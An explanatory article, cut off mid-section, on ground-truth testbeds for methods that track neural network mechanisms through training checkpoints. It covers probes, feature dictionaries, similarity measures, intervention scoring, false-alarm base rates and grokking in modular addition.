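# Ground-truth testbeds for methods that track neural network mechanisms during training

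## Why tracking a mechanism through training needs known answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Training changes a network in many thousands of small steps, and a different computation can replace the one behind an ability while the ability stays the same. Some researchers look for such replacements by comparing copies of the network saved during training. A ground-truth testbed is a network in which they already know that a replacement happened, and when, so they can test whether their methods detect it.

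A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights bit by bit to make the outputs fit the training data better, and afterwards they stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation for one particular input, so they differ from input to input. The calculation runs in stages called layers, and each layer works on the activations from the previous layer.

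Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy cases, single numbers) and carries a vector of activations for each one. An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions, and how much it moves from each position depends on the input. Each layer has several heads, followed by a block that works on every position separately. Heads and blocks add to the vector at a position rather than overwrite it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total, the residual stream, as a shared channel through which the components exchange information. This makes tracking harder, because something that an early layer wrote can remain in the residual stream whether or not any later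 layer uses it.

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Few developers publish theirs, but *Pythia* (2023) released the intermediate checkpoints of a suite of models made for research. Every model in the suite saw the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had seen by then. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on training dynamics, argues that even a finished model is only a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI should explain why a behaviour developed.

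### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A behaviour is what a network outputs for some class of inputs. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces it. Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use the task of deciding whether a list of *n* numbers is a permutation, meaning that it contains every number from 1 to *n* exactly once. With *n* = 3, [3,1,2] is a permutation and [1,2,2] is not. They chose this task because it is simple enough to program by hand and still allows quite different solutions, of which they wrote six.

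One solution is to sort the list and compare it with the target, [1,2,3]. Sorting [3,1,2] gives [1,2,3], which matches. Sorting [1,2,2] leaves it unchanged, and its third entry doesn't match. Another solution is to look for duplicates, which requires no sorting. Three entries that can take only three values either use each value once or repeat one (the pigeonhole principle), so checking whether any number repeats is enough.

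Sorting and counting give the same output on all 27 possible lists of length three. Suppose a network sorts at step 10,000 of training and counts at step 20,000. Its accuracy could stay the same throughout, and no test set of valid lists would reveal the switch.

The two mechanisms disagree on [1,2,7], which breaks the rule that entries lie between 1 and 3. Sorting and comparing yields "false", while looking for duplicates yields "true". The practical reason to care which mechanism a network has is that it determines what the network does on inputs nobody tested. This is not limited to toy examples. Biderman and colleagues point to several studies in which mechanisms varied widely between networks and behaviour on edge cases varied with them.

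A network can also change a lot internally while keeping its algorithm. If the sorting moves from one set of attention heads to another, the weights and the activations of every head involved change, but the network still sorts. A method for tracking mechanisms should not report this relocation as a replacement. Relocation seems to be common. Barez and colleagues cite work on series of checkpoints from pretrained language models in which the algorithm persisted while the components carrying it changed.

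### Three ways of comparing checkpoints

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. For the permutation task, that quantity might be the *k*-th smallest number in the list, read at position *k*, where a sorting network would put it. Across checkpoints, this probe should predict the number well while the network sorts and less well once it counts. A probe for how often each entry occurs should show the reverse.

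Choosing the quantity to probe for takes some care, because a sorting network also counts, in a sense. A transformer handles all positions in parallel, and *TracrBench* (2024), a set of programs for testing interpretability methods, explains that a sort written for a transformer first counts, for each entry, how many other entries are smaller, then uses those counts to rearrange the list. For [3,1,2] the counts are 2, 0 and 1. For [1,2,2] they are 0, 1 and 1, and the tie already reveals the duplicate. A probe for "some number occurs twice" would not help, because that quantity is the task's answer negated, and any network that solves the task must contain it.

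Even a well-chosen probe shows only that the information is present. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. In the example, remnants of the sorting stage could keep the probe's accuracy high long after the output stopped depending on them.

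Feature dictionaries do not require the researcher to pick a quantity in advance. A feature here is a recognisable piece of information, such as "this number occurs twice", and a feature dictionary is a learned set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild a network's activations. The rationale is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, but it would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually learn a dictionary from a single model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A crosscoder learns one dictionary jointly for two or more models or checkpoints, with a separate decoder for each,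 so a researcher can see which features they share.

If counting replaced sorting, dictionary features such as "the second-smallest number is 2" should fade from one checkpoint to the next, and features such as "this number occurs twice" should appear. But a feature's direction can rotate during further training. According to Barez and colleagues, current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the network now represents differently, so researchers could easily mistake a rotated feature for a new mechanism.

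Similarity measures give one number for how alike two networks' activations, weights or outputs are. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the two mechanisms here, because both produce the same ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure on activations, compares which inputs have similar activations in each network. An idealised sorting step produces the same result for [1,2,2] and [2,1,2]. A step that records how often each entry occurs produces different results for those two lists (1, 2, 2 and 2, 1, 2), but the same result for [1,2,2] and [3,1,1]. Which inputs have similar activations therefore depends on the mechanism, so CKA should be lower between checkpoints on opposite sides of the switch than between checkpoints on the same side.

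The result depends on which lists are compared. All six permutations sort to [1,2,3] and have counts of 1, 1, 1, so a researcher who used only permutations would see no difference at these steps. Reordering the neurons does not affect CKA, so the simplest kind of relocation would not change the score. But a drop in CKA could mean that counting had replaced sorting or that the network had started to represent something irrelevant to the task, and the score alone does not distinguish between them. Barez and colleagues also note that the literature on these measures mostly concerns whether separately trained networks end up alike, rather than what changed within one training run.

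### Nothing to check against

Suppose a researcher applies all three methods to the checkpoints of an ordinary language model. Between two checkpoints, many dictionary features are replaced by others, CKA dips, and one probe gets worse. One mechanism may have replaced another, a mechanism may have moved, or the methods may be picking up noise. The researcher can't look up which of these happened, because training produces weights but no description of what they compute.

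Knowing a good solution to the task does not establish which mechanism a network learned, either. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and compared RASP programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. For reversing a sequence, the program and the trained network had strikingly similar attention patterns, but the network appeared to compute the sequence's length by a different mechanism. The comparison used only finished networks, not checkpoints from training.

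A method can't be trusted just because its output makes sense. The best evidence for this comes from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier's prediction. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the highlighted images before and after. Two of the methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, gave different images once the weights were random, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave practically the same images however many layers were randomized. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

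*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges this result on the grounds that confounding factors affect the test. It found guided and plain backpropagation equally good on a set of custom tasks, so the method may not be entirely to blame. Still, on ordinary images, a convincing picture was poor evidence that it depended on the trained weights.

Feature dictionaries have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on *Pythia* models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model describe what activates it and then use the description to judge new examples. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Features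 scored near chance in a control where the researchers replaced the trained model's token vectors with random noise, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

This finding is weaker for the smaller models, where the gap between trained and random networks was clearer. Features in random networks also tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those in trained networks, did not grow more complex in deeper layers. Training had therefore changed the features in ways that the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure which even a random network passes along, though they leave the cause open. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network and found that partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

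Biderman and colleagues treat the saliency and SAE results as instances of the same open problem, which is how to distinguish structure in the input data from structure in the network's processing of it, and both from what researchers read into the results. Although neither result comes from following a network through a series of checkpoints, both bear on that work because a series that covers all of training starts with a random network. One of the random networks that Heap and colleagues used was *Pythia*'s own checkpoint from before the first training step. If a dictionary already yields well-described features there, a researcher could trace how they persist, split and vanish through training, and the resulting account might reflect the input text more than any mechanism.

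Researchers can also intervene, changing part of a network and watching whether the behaviour changes. This is better evidence than a readable description, but the scores that summarise interventions can mislead as well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a behaviour. A standard way to score a circuit is to replace the signals outside it with signals from other inputs and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that automated search methods had found in pretrained language models. Depending on the search method, the circuit with the worse behaviour got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These circuits were in finished models, whereas comparing checkpoints requires at least two such judgements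 and then a judgement of the difference.

The alternative is to try the methods on a known transition, in which one mechanism replaces another and the experimenter knows when and how this happens without relying on the method under test. Three kinds of testbed come close to this. Toy tasks are problems small enough for researchers to have worked out which solution a trained network uses. Compiled transformers have weights that a compiler writes from a human-readable program, so a researcher can be certain, for example, which of two networks sorts and which counts. Planted changes are changes of mechanism that an experimenter causes deliberately by altering the data, labels or training objective at a chosen step.

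The first question is whether probes, dictionaries and similarity measures recover the transitions in such networks. It is much harder to answer whether success there predicts success on a large language model. Sharkey and colleagues support testing on networks with known explanations, but warn that a field that concentrates on small toy models may reward methods that fail in realistic settings. A hand-written sorting network only sorts and compares, whereas a language model does thousands of things with the same weights, so a method that finds the switch in the sorting network may still miss one in a language model.

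## What counts as a known transition, and how a method is scored on one

Before claiming that a network switched from sorting to counting, a researcher needs a way to test whether it sorts. The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on a second input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network used the proposed algorithm.

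Neither [1,2,2] nor [1,1,3] is a permutation. If a sorting network keeps the third entry of the sorted list in one activation, copying that activation from the run on [1,1,3] into the run on [1,2,2] changes the sorted list to [1,2,3]. The network should then answer "true", although the right answer for both original lists is "false". A counting network might pass this test on one pair by luck, but not on many pairs.

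A known transition is a period of training before which the network passes the intervention tests that follow from algorithm A and fails those that follow from algorithm B, and after which the reverse is true. The experimenter has to know both algorithms, and when the transition starts and ends, without relying on the method under test.

### Events that resemble a transition

Behaviour can change while the old mechanism stays intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. The model typically learned a small transformation on top of them, which the paper calls a wrapper, and a capability that seemed lost came back after a few more training steps on a task that needed it. This evidence compares models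 before and after fine-tuning rather than across a series of checkpoints.

The activations can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Two examples are relocation and a change of coordinates, in which one layer rotates or reorders its output and the next layer adjusts to match.

Gradual mixing is harder to classify. Sun and Toneva describe a network that runs two circuits side by side and averages their outputs, and show that both circuits are valid descriptions of it. If training slowly shifts the weighting from one circuit to the other, there is no single moment of replacement.

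| Case | What happens in the network | What a good method should return |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Counting takes over from sorting | A transition, with its start and end |
| Changed behaviour, old mechanism intact | The network still sorts, but a late layer now reverses the answer | A change of output, with sorting still in place |
| Relocation | Other attention heads take over the sorting | No transition, and the new location |
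| Rotated or permuted coordinates | The same heads sort, but write the result in different directions or a different order | No change |
| Gradual mixing | Both mechanisms run, and counting gains influence over the output | Both mechanisms, with the influence of each at every checkpoint |
| Unrelated learning | The network learns a second task and still sorts | No change in this mechanism |

An arbitrary cutoff is most misleading when mechanisms mix. A method that reports whichever mechanism has more than half the influence will assign a precise date to a gradual change. Circuit sizes that depend on a threshold can jump in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such a jump between two checkpoints of a small network.

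### Where the ground truth comes from

Ground truth is strongest when researchers build the mechanism into the network, as in a compiled transformer. They lose some of this certainty when they use networks that look more natural. Sun and Toneva needed 100 different networks for each of their six permutation programs, so they trained new ones to respond to interventions as the compiled network does. These networks share the program only to the extent that the training worked. All of them got at least 96% of lists right, which is close to the program but not an exact match.

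The schedule of a planted change gives weaker ground truth because it shows what the experimenter did, but not how the network responded. The network might replace the old mechanism, put a wrapper over it, or run the old and new mechanisms together.

Ground truth inferred by earlier reverse engineering is the weakest kind, because it relies on the same family of tools that the testbed is meant to evaluate. If the evidence that a toy network changed its algorithm came from probes, agreement with it provides only weak support for a new probing method. Checking the ground truth with a different kind of evidence, such as disabling components, makes this less circular. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after another. Before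 they searched for circuits, they disabled components directly and confirmed in six networks that the two rules depended on different groups of components. Their circuit search then found the difference. Because they compared two rules inside finished networks, this tests whether the search can separate mechanisms, but not whether it can identify when a mechanism changed during training.

A scheduled change in the training data can come well before the change in mechanism it causes. Suppose an experimenter changes the labels at step 10,000. Interchange interventions show that sorting controls the output until step 12,000, both sorting and counting influence it until step 15,000, and only counting does after that. An alarm at step 13,000 is late relative to the label change, but it falls within the transition. An alarm at step 10,100 seems prompt, but it precedes any change of mechanism and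 probably reflects the new data.

So a planted change needs separate measurements of when the rebuilding began and when it ended. The training loss usually doesn't show either time. Barez and colleagues note that many abilities contribute to the overall loss at once, so most transitions are too small to show up as a bump in it, and a flat curve is no evidence that nothing happened.

### Several explanations for one network

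The definition above assumes that a network passes the tests for one algorithm and fails those for the other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is often false. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameters. The paper applies this term to mechanistic interpretability, asking whether the field's standard criteria determine a single explanation.

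Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, for instance as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network is small enough that they could enumerate all its circuits, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions succeeded every time. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

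The same happened across many small networks. Fewer than 2% had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and the network, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer, although the decrease levelled off after four gates.

This is a serious problem for tracking because a researcher could fit one XOR algorithm to one checkpoint and the other algorithm to the next, and report a transition even if the weights were identical.

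Some of this multiplicity is harmless for tracking. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a change from one to the other is at most a relocation. The problem is that different algorithms also fit the network.

It is less clear whether larger models have the problem to the same degree, because nobody can enumerate their circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five finished *Pythia* models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how often the copied tokens appeared in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but circuits found on one group of tokens worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches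 on the same group of tokens gave different circuits. If these circuits had come from successive checkpoints, comparing their structure would have suggested a change of mechanism where there was none. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

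One reply is to fix the level of description in advance by listing the candidate algorithms, their intermediate variables, and the ways activations may be translated into those variables. The choice of allowed translations matters. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation may be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed 100% of interchange interventions for a task they could not perform, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Across *Pythia* checkpoints, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. A researcher who allowed powerful translations would therefore find the algorithm already present at the first checkpoint and miss its development.

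Allowing only linear translations avoids this but assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks sometimes do not. No choice of which translations to allow seems neutral, but the researcher can at least choose before looking at the results and keep the same choice for every checkpoint.

More interventions also remove some of the ambiguity. If two parallel pathways can each produce the output alone, a circuit containing either one passes the usual test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that intervening on single components as well restores a unique answer in this case. He and colleagues give an extreme example of two noisy networks with different wiring whose inputs and outputs at a given delay are statistically identical, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit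 gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The other main reply is to ask only whether two networks share an algorithm, without naming it. That may be enough for tracking. Sun and Toneva's test, congruity, first makes variants of each network by altering only components that the behaviour does not depend on. It then checks whether a network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks share a mechanism, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

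They tried this on the 600 networks for permutation detection, using lists of ten numbers. Four of the six programs sort and two count. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. These were separately built networks, not checkpoints, but the result is encouraging because the score reflected the broad difference in algorithm despite large differences in size and architecture.

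The 0.43 also shows that appealing to equivalence does not avoid the first reply. The four sorting programs differ in what they do after sorting. For example, one looks at the differences between neighbouring entries, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Whether they count as the same mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva prove this more generally. If any level of description is acceptable, one can always choose a level that contains only the input and the output, which makes all networks with the same behaviour equivalent.

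The objection is less of a problem for testbeds than for work on ordinary networks, because the experimenter has already chosen a level of description in writing the programs or designing the change. Still, a method that gives the right date but describes the algorithm in different, equally valid terms deserves credit for the date.

### The scores

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of true transitions for which a method raises an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no transition occurred. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Accuracy is misleading here because if a run has 100 intervals between checkpoints and only one contains a transition, a method that never raises an alarm is right for 99% of the intervals.

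An alarm need not fall on exactly the right checkpoint, so the experimenter has to set a tolerance. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026), which dealt with changes in software speed, accepted any alarm within five time steps of a true change. There was no known answer for these data, so eleven engineers marked the changes by eye. For 22% of the marks, no other engineer who saw the same data had placed one within five steps.

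Delay is the time from the start of the transition to the alarm. It matters most for a method that runs during training and can use only the checkpoints so far. A method that runs after training can use the whole series and should be more precise, so the two kinds should not be scored on the same scale.

Localisation is the ability to name the components that changed. In a compiled transformer, the experimenter can compare the named components with the compiler's list and count the wrong and missing ones. In a trained network with redundant pathways, several lists may be right, so it is fairer to test whether the named components implement the new mechanism than to require a match with one particular list.

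Similarity measures do not raise alarms, so they need a different score. The experimenter divides the checkpoints into a block before the transition and a block after it. The score is the average similarity of checkpoint pairs within a block minus the average similarity of pairs from different blocks. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) used CKA to compare the epochs (passes through the training data) of training runs and found such blocks. Their boundaries coincided with known phases of training in only some layers.

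This score is flawed because checkpoints far apart in training tend to differ even without a transition. Suppose similarity falls by 0.01 with every checkpoint of distance and no transition occurs. Ten checkpoints, divided in the middle, are on average two steps apart within a block and five across blocks, so the score is 0.03. Experimenters should therefore subtract the score of comparable runs without a transition. Tests of the sensitivity and specificity of similarity measures address the same weakness more generally.

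### Why false alarms dominate

A method with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per interval can still have low precision when transitions are rare. In a run with 100 intervals and one true transition, it raises on average 0.9 correct alarms and 99 × 0.05, or about 5, false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.9 out of 5.85, or roughly 15%.

Perfect detection would raise precision only to 17%, whereas keeping the original detection rate and reducing false alarms to one per 1,000 intervals would raise it to 90%. Saving checkpoints more often lowers precision unless the false-alarm rate per interval falls proportionally. At 5% per interval, 1,000 intervals would produce about 50 false alarms for the same single transition.

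The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces its history in computer intrusion detection, where Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. According to Erbacher, people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low that rate must be. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes the related point that precision measured on one dataset does not carry over to another in which the event is rarer. A testbed in which every run contains a transition will therefore overstate a method's precision on runs where transitions are rarer.

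Testbeds also need many runs without a transition, because it takes a lot of such training to establish that a false-alarm rate is low. A method that raises no alarm in 100 independent intervals without a transition could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, if it detects 90% of transitions, its precision in the example would be only 23%.

### A known-answer test of training monitors

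An experiment from October 2026 did include such runs, with full series of checkpoints and a date for each event. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) asked whether the signals people watch during training reveal that a network is losing something it has learned. The networks were encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They trained without labels, so the usual signs of progress were the training loss and statistics of the features.

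Kakati used synthetic images of particle showers that depend on three known factors: the shower's energy and two factors that determine its shape. The encoder, a transformer with 0.7 million parameters, was trained on pairs of images that shared all three factors and differed only in random graininess. One term of the loss rewarded similar features for both images, and a second kept the features spread out. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted linear probes for the three factors and defined the encoder's readability as their average score on new images.

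In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly. A run counted as declining if it ended at least 0.07 below its peak, and the onset was the first checkpoint by which a fifth of the drop had happened. Most declines were much larger than that threshold. In the 28 declining runs that Kakati used to test the monitors, median readability peaked at 0.97 and ended at 0.77. The onset varied between runs that differed only in random seed, and one run never declined, so the training recipe alone did not determine when the decline would begin.

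The training loss kept falling during the decline. On eight of the eleven signals, the declining runs scored better than comparable runs without a decline at every checkpoint after the onset. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was always at or after the onset, and choosing it lost as much readability as choosing the last checkpoint.

A signal that moves in the wrong direction could still reveal a decline by changing suddenly. Kakati therefore applied three standard change-point detectors to every signal. CUSUM adds up deviations from the expected course and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. EWMA tracks a running average that gives recent values the most weight. Page–Hinkley compares a cumulative total with its earlier highs and lows. Kakati set each detector's alarm threshold 10% above the highest value that detector reached in eight control runs, which used a different distribution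 of shapes and had no decline.

The test covered 41 runs, 28 with a decline and 13 without. Two declines began too late for scoring, which left 26. An alarm was timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset, before or after. The best combinations of signal and detector gave timely alarms for 9 of the 26 declines, but Kakati picked them in hindsight from many combinations, so 9 is a generous figure. Alarms based on the loss were timely for 4.

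Three signals reached 9, but they differed in false alarms. The term that keeps the features spread out raised alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, a measure of how quickly the feature variances fall off in 5, and an estimate of the features' dimension in 6 or 7. Even the first signal would be a poor monitor where declines are rare. If one run in twenty declined and these rates held, only about one in ten of its alarms would be a timely warning, though 13 runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

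The result concerns representations that decline, not one algorithm replacing another. Readability measures what probes can recover, and Kakati notes that the information may still be there in a form they cannot read. The ground truth is stronger for the factors, which were built into the image generator, than for the onsets, which came from probes under a rule that Kakati settled after looking at most of the runs. The monitors were general signs of training quality, not designed to track mechanisms. The danger of trusting a signal because it keeps improving still applies to methods that do track them.

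One monitor, based on a statistic called LiDAR that compares groups of related images, did work, but by accident. Kakati at first built the groups incorrectly, grouping images with the same energy but different shapes. With a detector calibrated against the control runs, this version caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. The correct version caught at most one decline. But building the incorrect groups requires knowing which factors generate the images, and these are unknown in ordinary training.

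## Toy tasks in which training itself replaces one solution with another

In a few toy tasks, training replaces one algorithm with another even though the data and the objective stay the same, whereas Kakati's encoders lost information during training without switching algorithms. The best-studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and must output the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a fixed number *P*. On a clock face, for example, *P* is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

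Small transformers often learn this task in two stages. They soon answer every training example correctly but fail on pairs they have not seen. Much later, their accuracy on unseen pairs climbs steeply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer with *P* = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000. The network first memorised the training answers, which didn't help it with other pairs, and by the end it computed the sum with an algorithm that works for every pair.

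### Addition as rotation

The final network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle rather than the angle itself, so it has to combine them with the trigonometric identities for sums:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

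sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

If *P* = 5 and *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The number 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of the number 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 4 is divided by 5.

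To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it can compute from the same sines and cosines. In the example, the score is 1 for *c* = 2, 0.31 for *c* = 1 and 3, and −0.81 for *c* = 0 and 4.

When *P* is large, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With *P* = 113, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores 0.998, whichever frequency the network uses. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The right answer scores 1 on all of them, whereas a wrong answer that scores well on one tends to score badly on others. If the five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the number next to it would total about −2.

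The evidence for this algorithm includes interventions as well as patterns in the weights. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the five key frequencies from the network's outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output uses for these frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

### Dating the change

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two measures to check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every frequency except the key ones from the outputs, so it shows how well the network would do with the Fourier algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion should barely affect memorised answers, because they should be spread thinly over all frequencies,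 but it stops the Fourier algorithm from working because the algorithm depends on the key frequencies.

The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

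During circuit formation, the network comes to depend on the key frequencies for its answers on the training data, but its test loss hardly moves, probably because the memorised part still contributes to every output. Restricted loss excludes that contribution, which would explain why it falls thousands of epochs before test loss does. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when training removes the memorised part.

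A tester who dated the transition by test accuracy would therefore count an alarm at epoch 5,000 as false, although the Fourier algorithm was already forming. The two mechanisms mix gradually, and both influence the output for thousands of epochs, so the reference answer should be an interval rather than a single date.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive the change, because the Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok, so experimenters can easily produce runs without a transition. But grokking may be too easy a test, because the sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and then drops sharply during cleanup. A method that tracked only this sum could date the transition fairly well without identifying either solution.

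Barez and colleagues describe further ways to control grokking. The size of the initial weights can cause or prevent it, and a theory of competing circuits correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes from generalising back to memorising. They also note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. This is fine for labelling a testbed, but the labels can miss temporary mechanisms. For example, a restricted loss based on the final five frequencies would miss any others that the network used only in the middle of training.

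### What happens after grokking

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tracked the same kind of transition without assuming an algorithm in advance. The method looks for a core, a small set of directions in the activations that is both sufficient and necessary for the task. It selects directions along which the activations vary strongly and to which the outputs are sensitive. Schiffman then tested each core by deleting it and, separately, by deleting everything else.

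In three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53, compact cores appeared around epoch 800, when test accuracy jumped. Schiffman also fitted the linear map that turns the core's activations for one sum into those for the next. At grokking, this map became a set of rotations, as the Fourier algorithm requires.

The date differs from the one restricted loss would give, because restricted loss starts to improve well before test accuracy does. This may follow from the definition of a core, since a set of directions that has to carry the whole task can hardly appear while memorisation still dominates the output. Two sound methods can disagree about when a transition happened because they measure different points in it.

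The network kept changing after it grokked. When Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of separate rotations approached 26, the most that addition modulo 53 allows. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but Schiffman had to delete more dimensions to break the network, so most of the new ones were redundant copies of the same computation. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

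Weight decay makes a mechanism spread out because it penalises the squares of the weights. One rotation with strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1. Two equally useful rotations with strength 0.5 together have the same effect, but their penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

This spreading makes a useful test for tracking methods. If a researcher deleted the same few directions at every checkpoint, the effect of the deletion would fade, and the researcher might conclude that the mechanism had disappeared when it had only acquired backups. How far the mechanism spreads probably depends on the set-up, because Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs with weight decay and described a network that used only five frequencies.

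Results from one grokking run may also fail to carry over to another. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) took checkpoints of networks learning addition modulo 97, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, and measured the effect on test loss 500 steps after each checkpoint. The effect was highly reproducible for a given checkpoint, and fifteen statistics of the weights, activations and gradients helped to predict it within a run. Truong then used these statistics to match checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. This appeared to work 16.1% better than matching on weight size and loss alone, but 30% of placebo versions, in which some of the statistics were shuffled between runs, did at least as well. Truong contrasts this comparison across runs with another group's similarity measure, which is computed from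 weights alone and compares modular-addition checkpoints within a single run.

### Clock and Pizza

There is more than one way to add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and distinguished two algorithms, both of which place the numbers on circles. Their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is the Clock. For one frequency, it gives a candidate *c* the score

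Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

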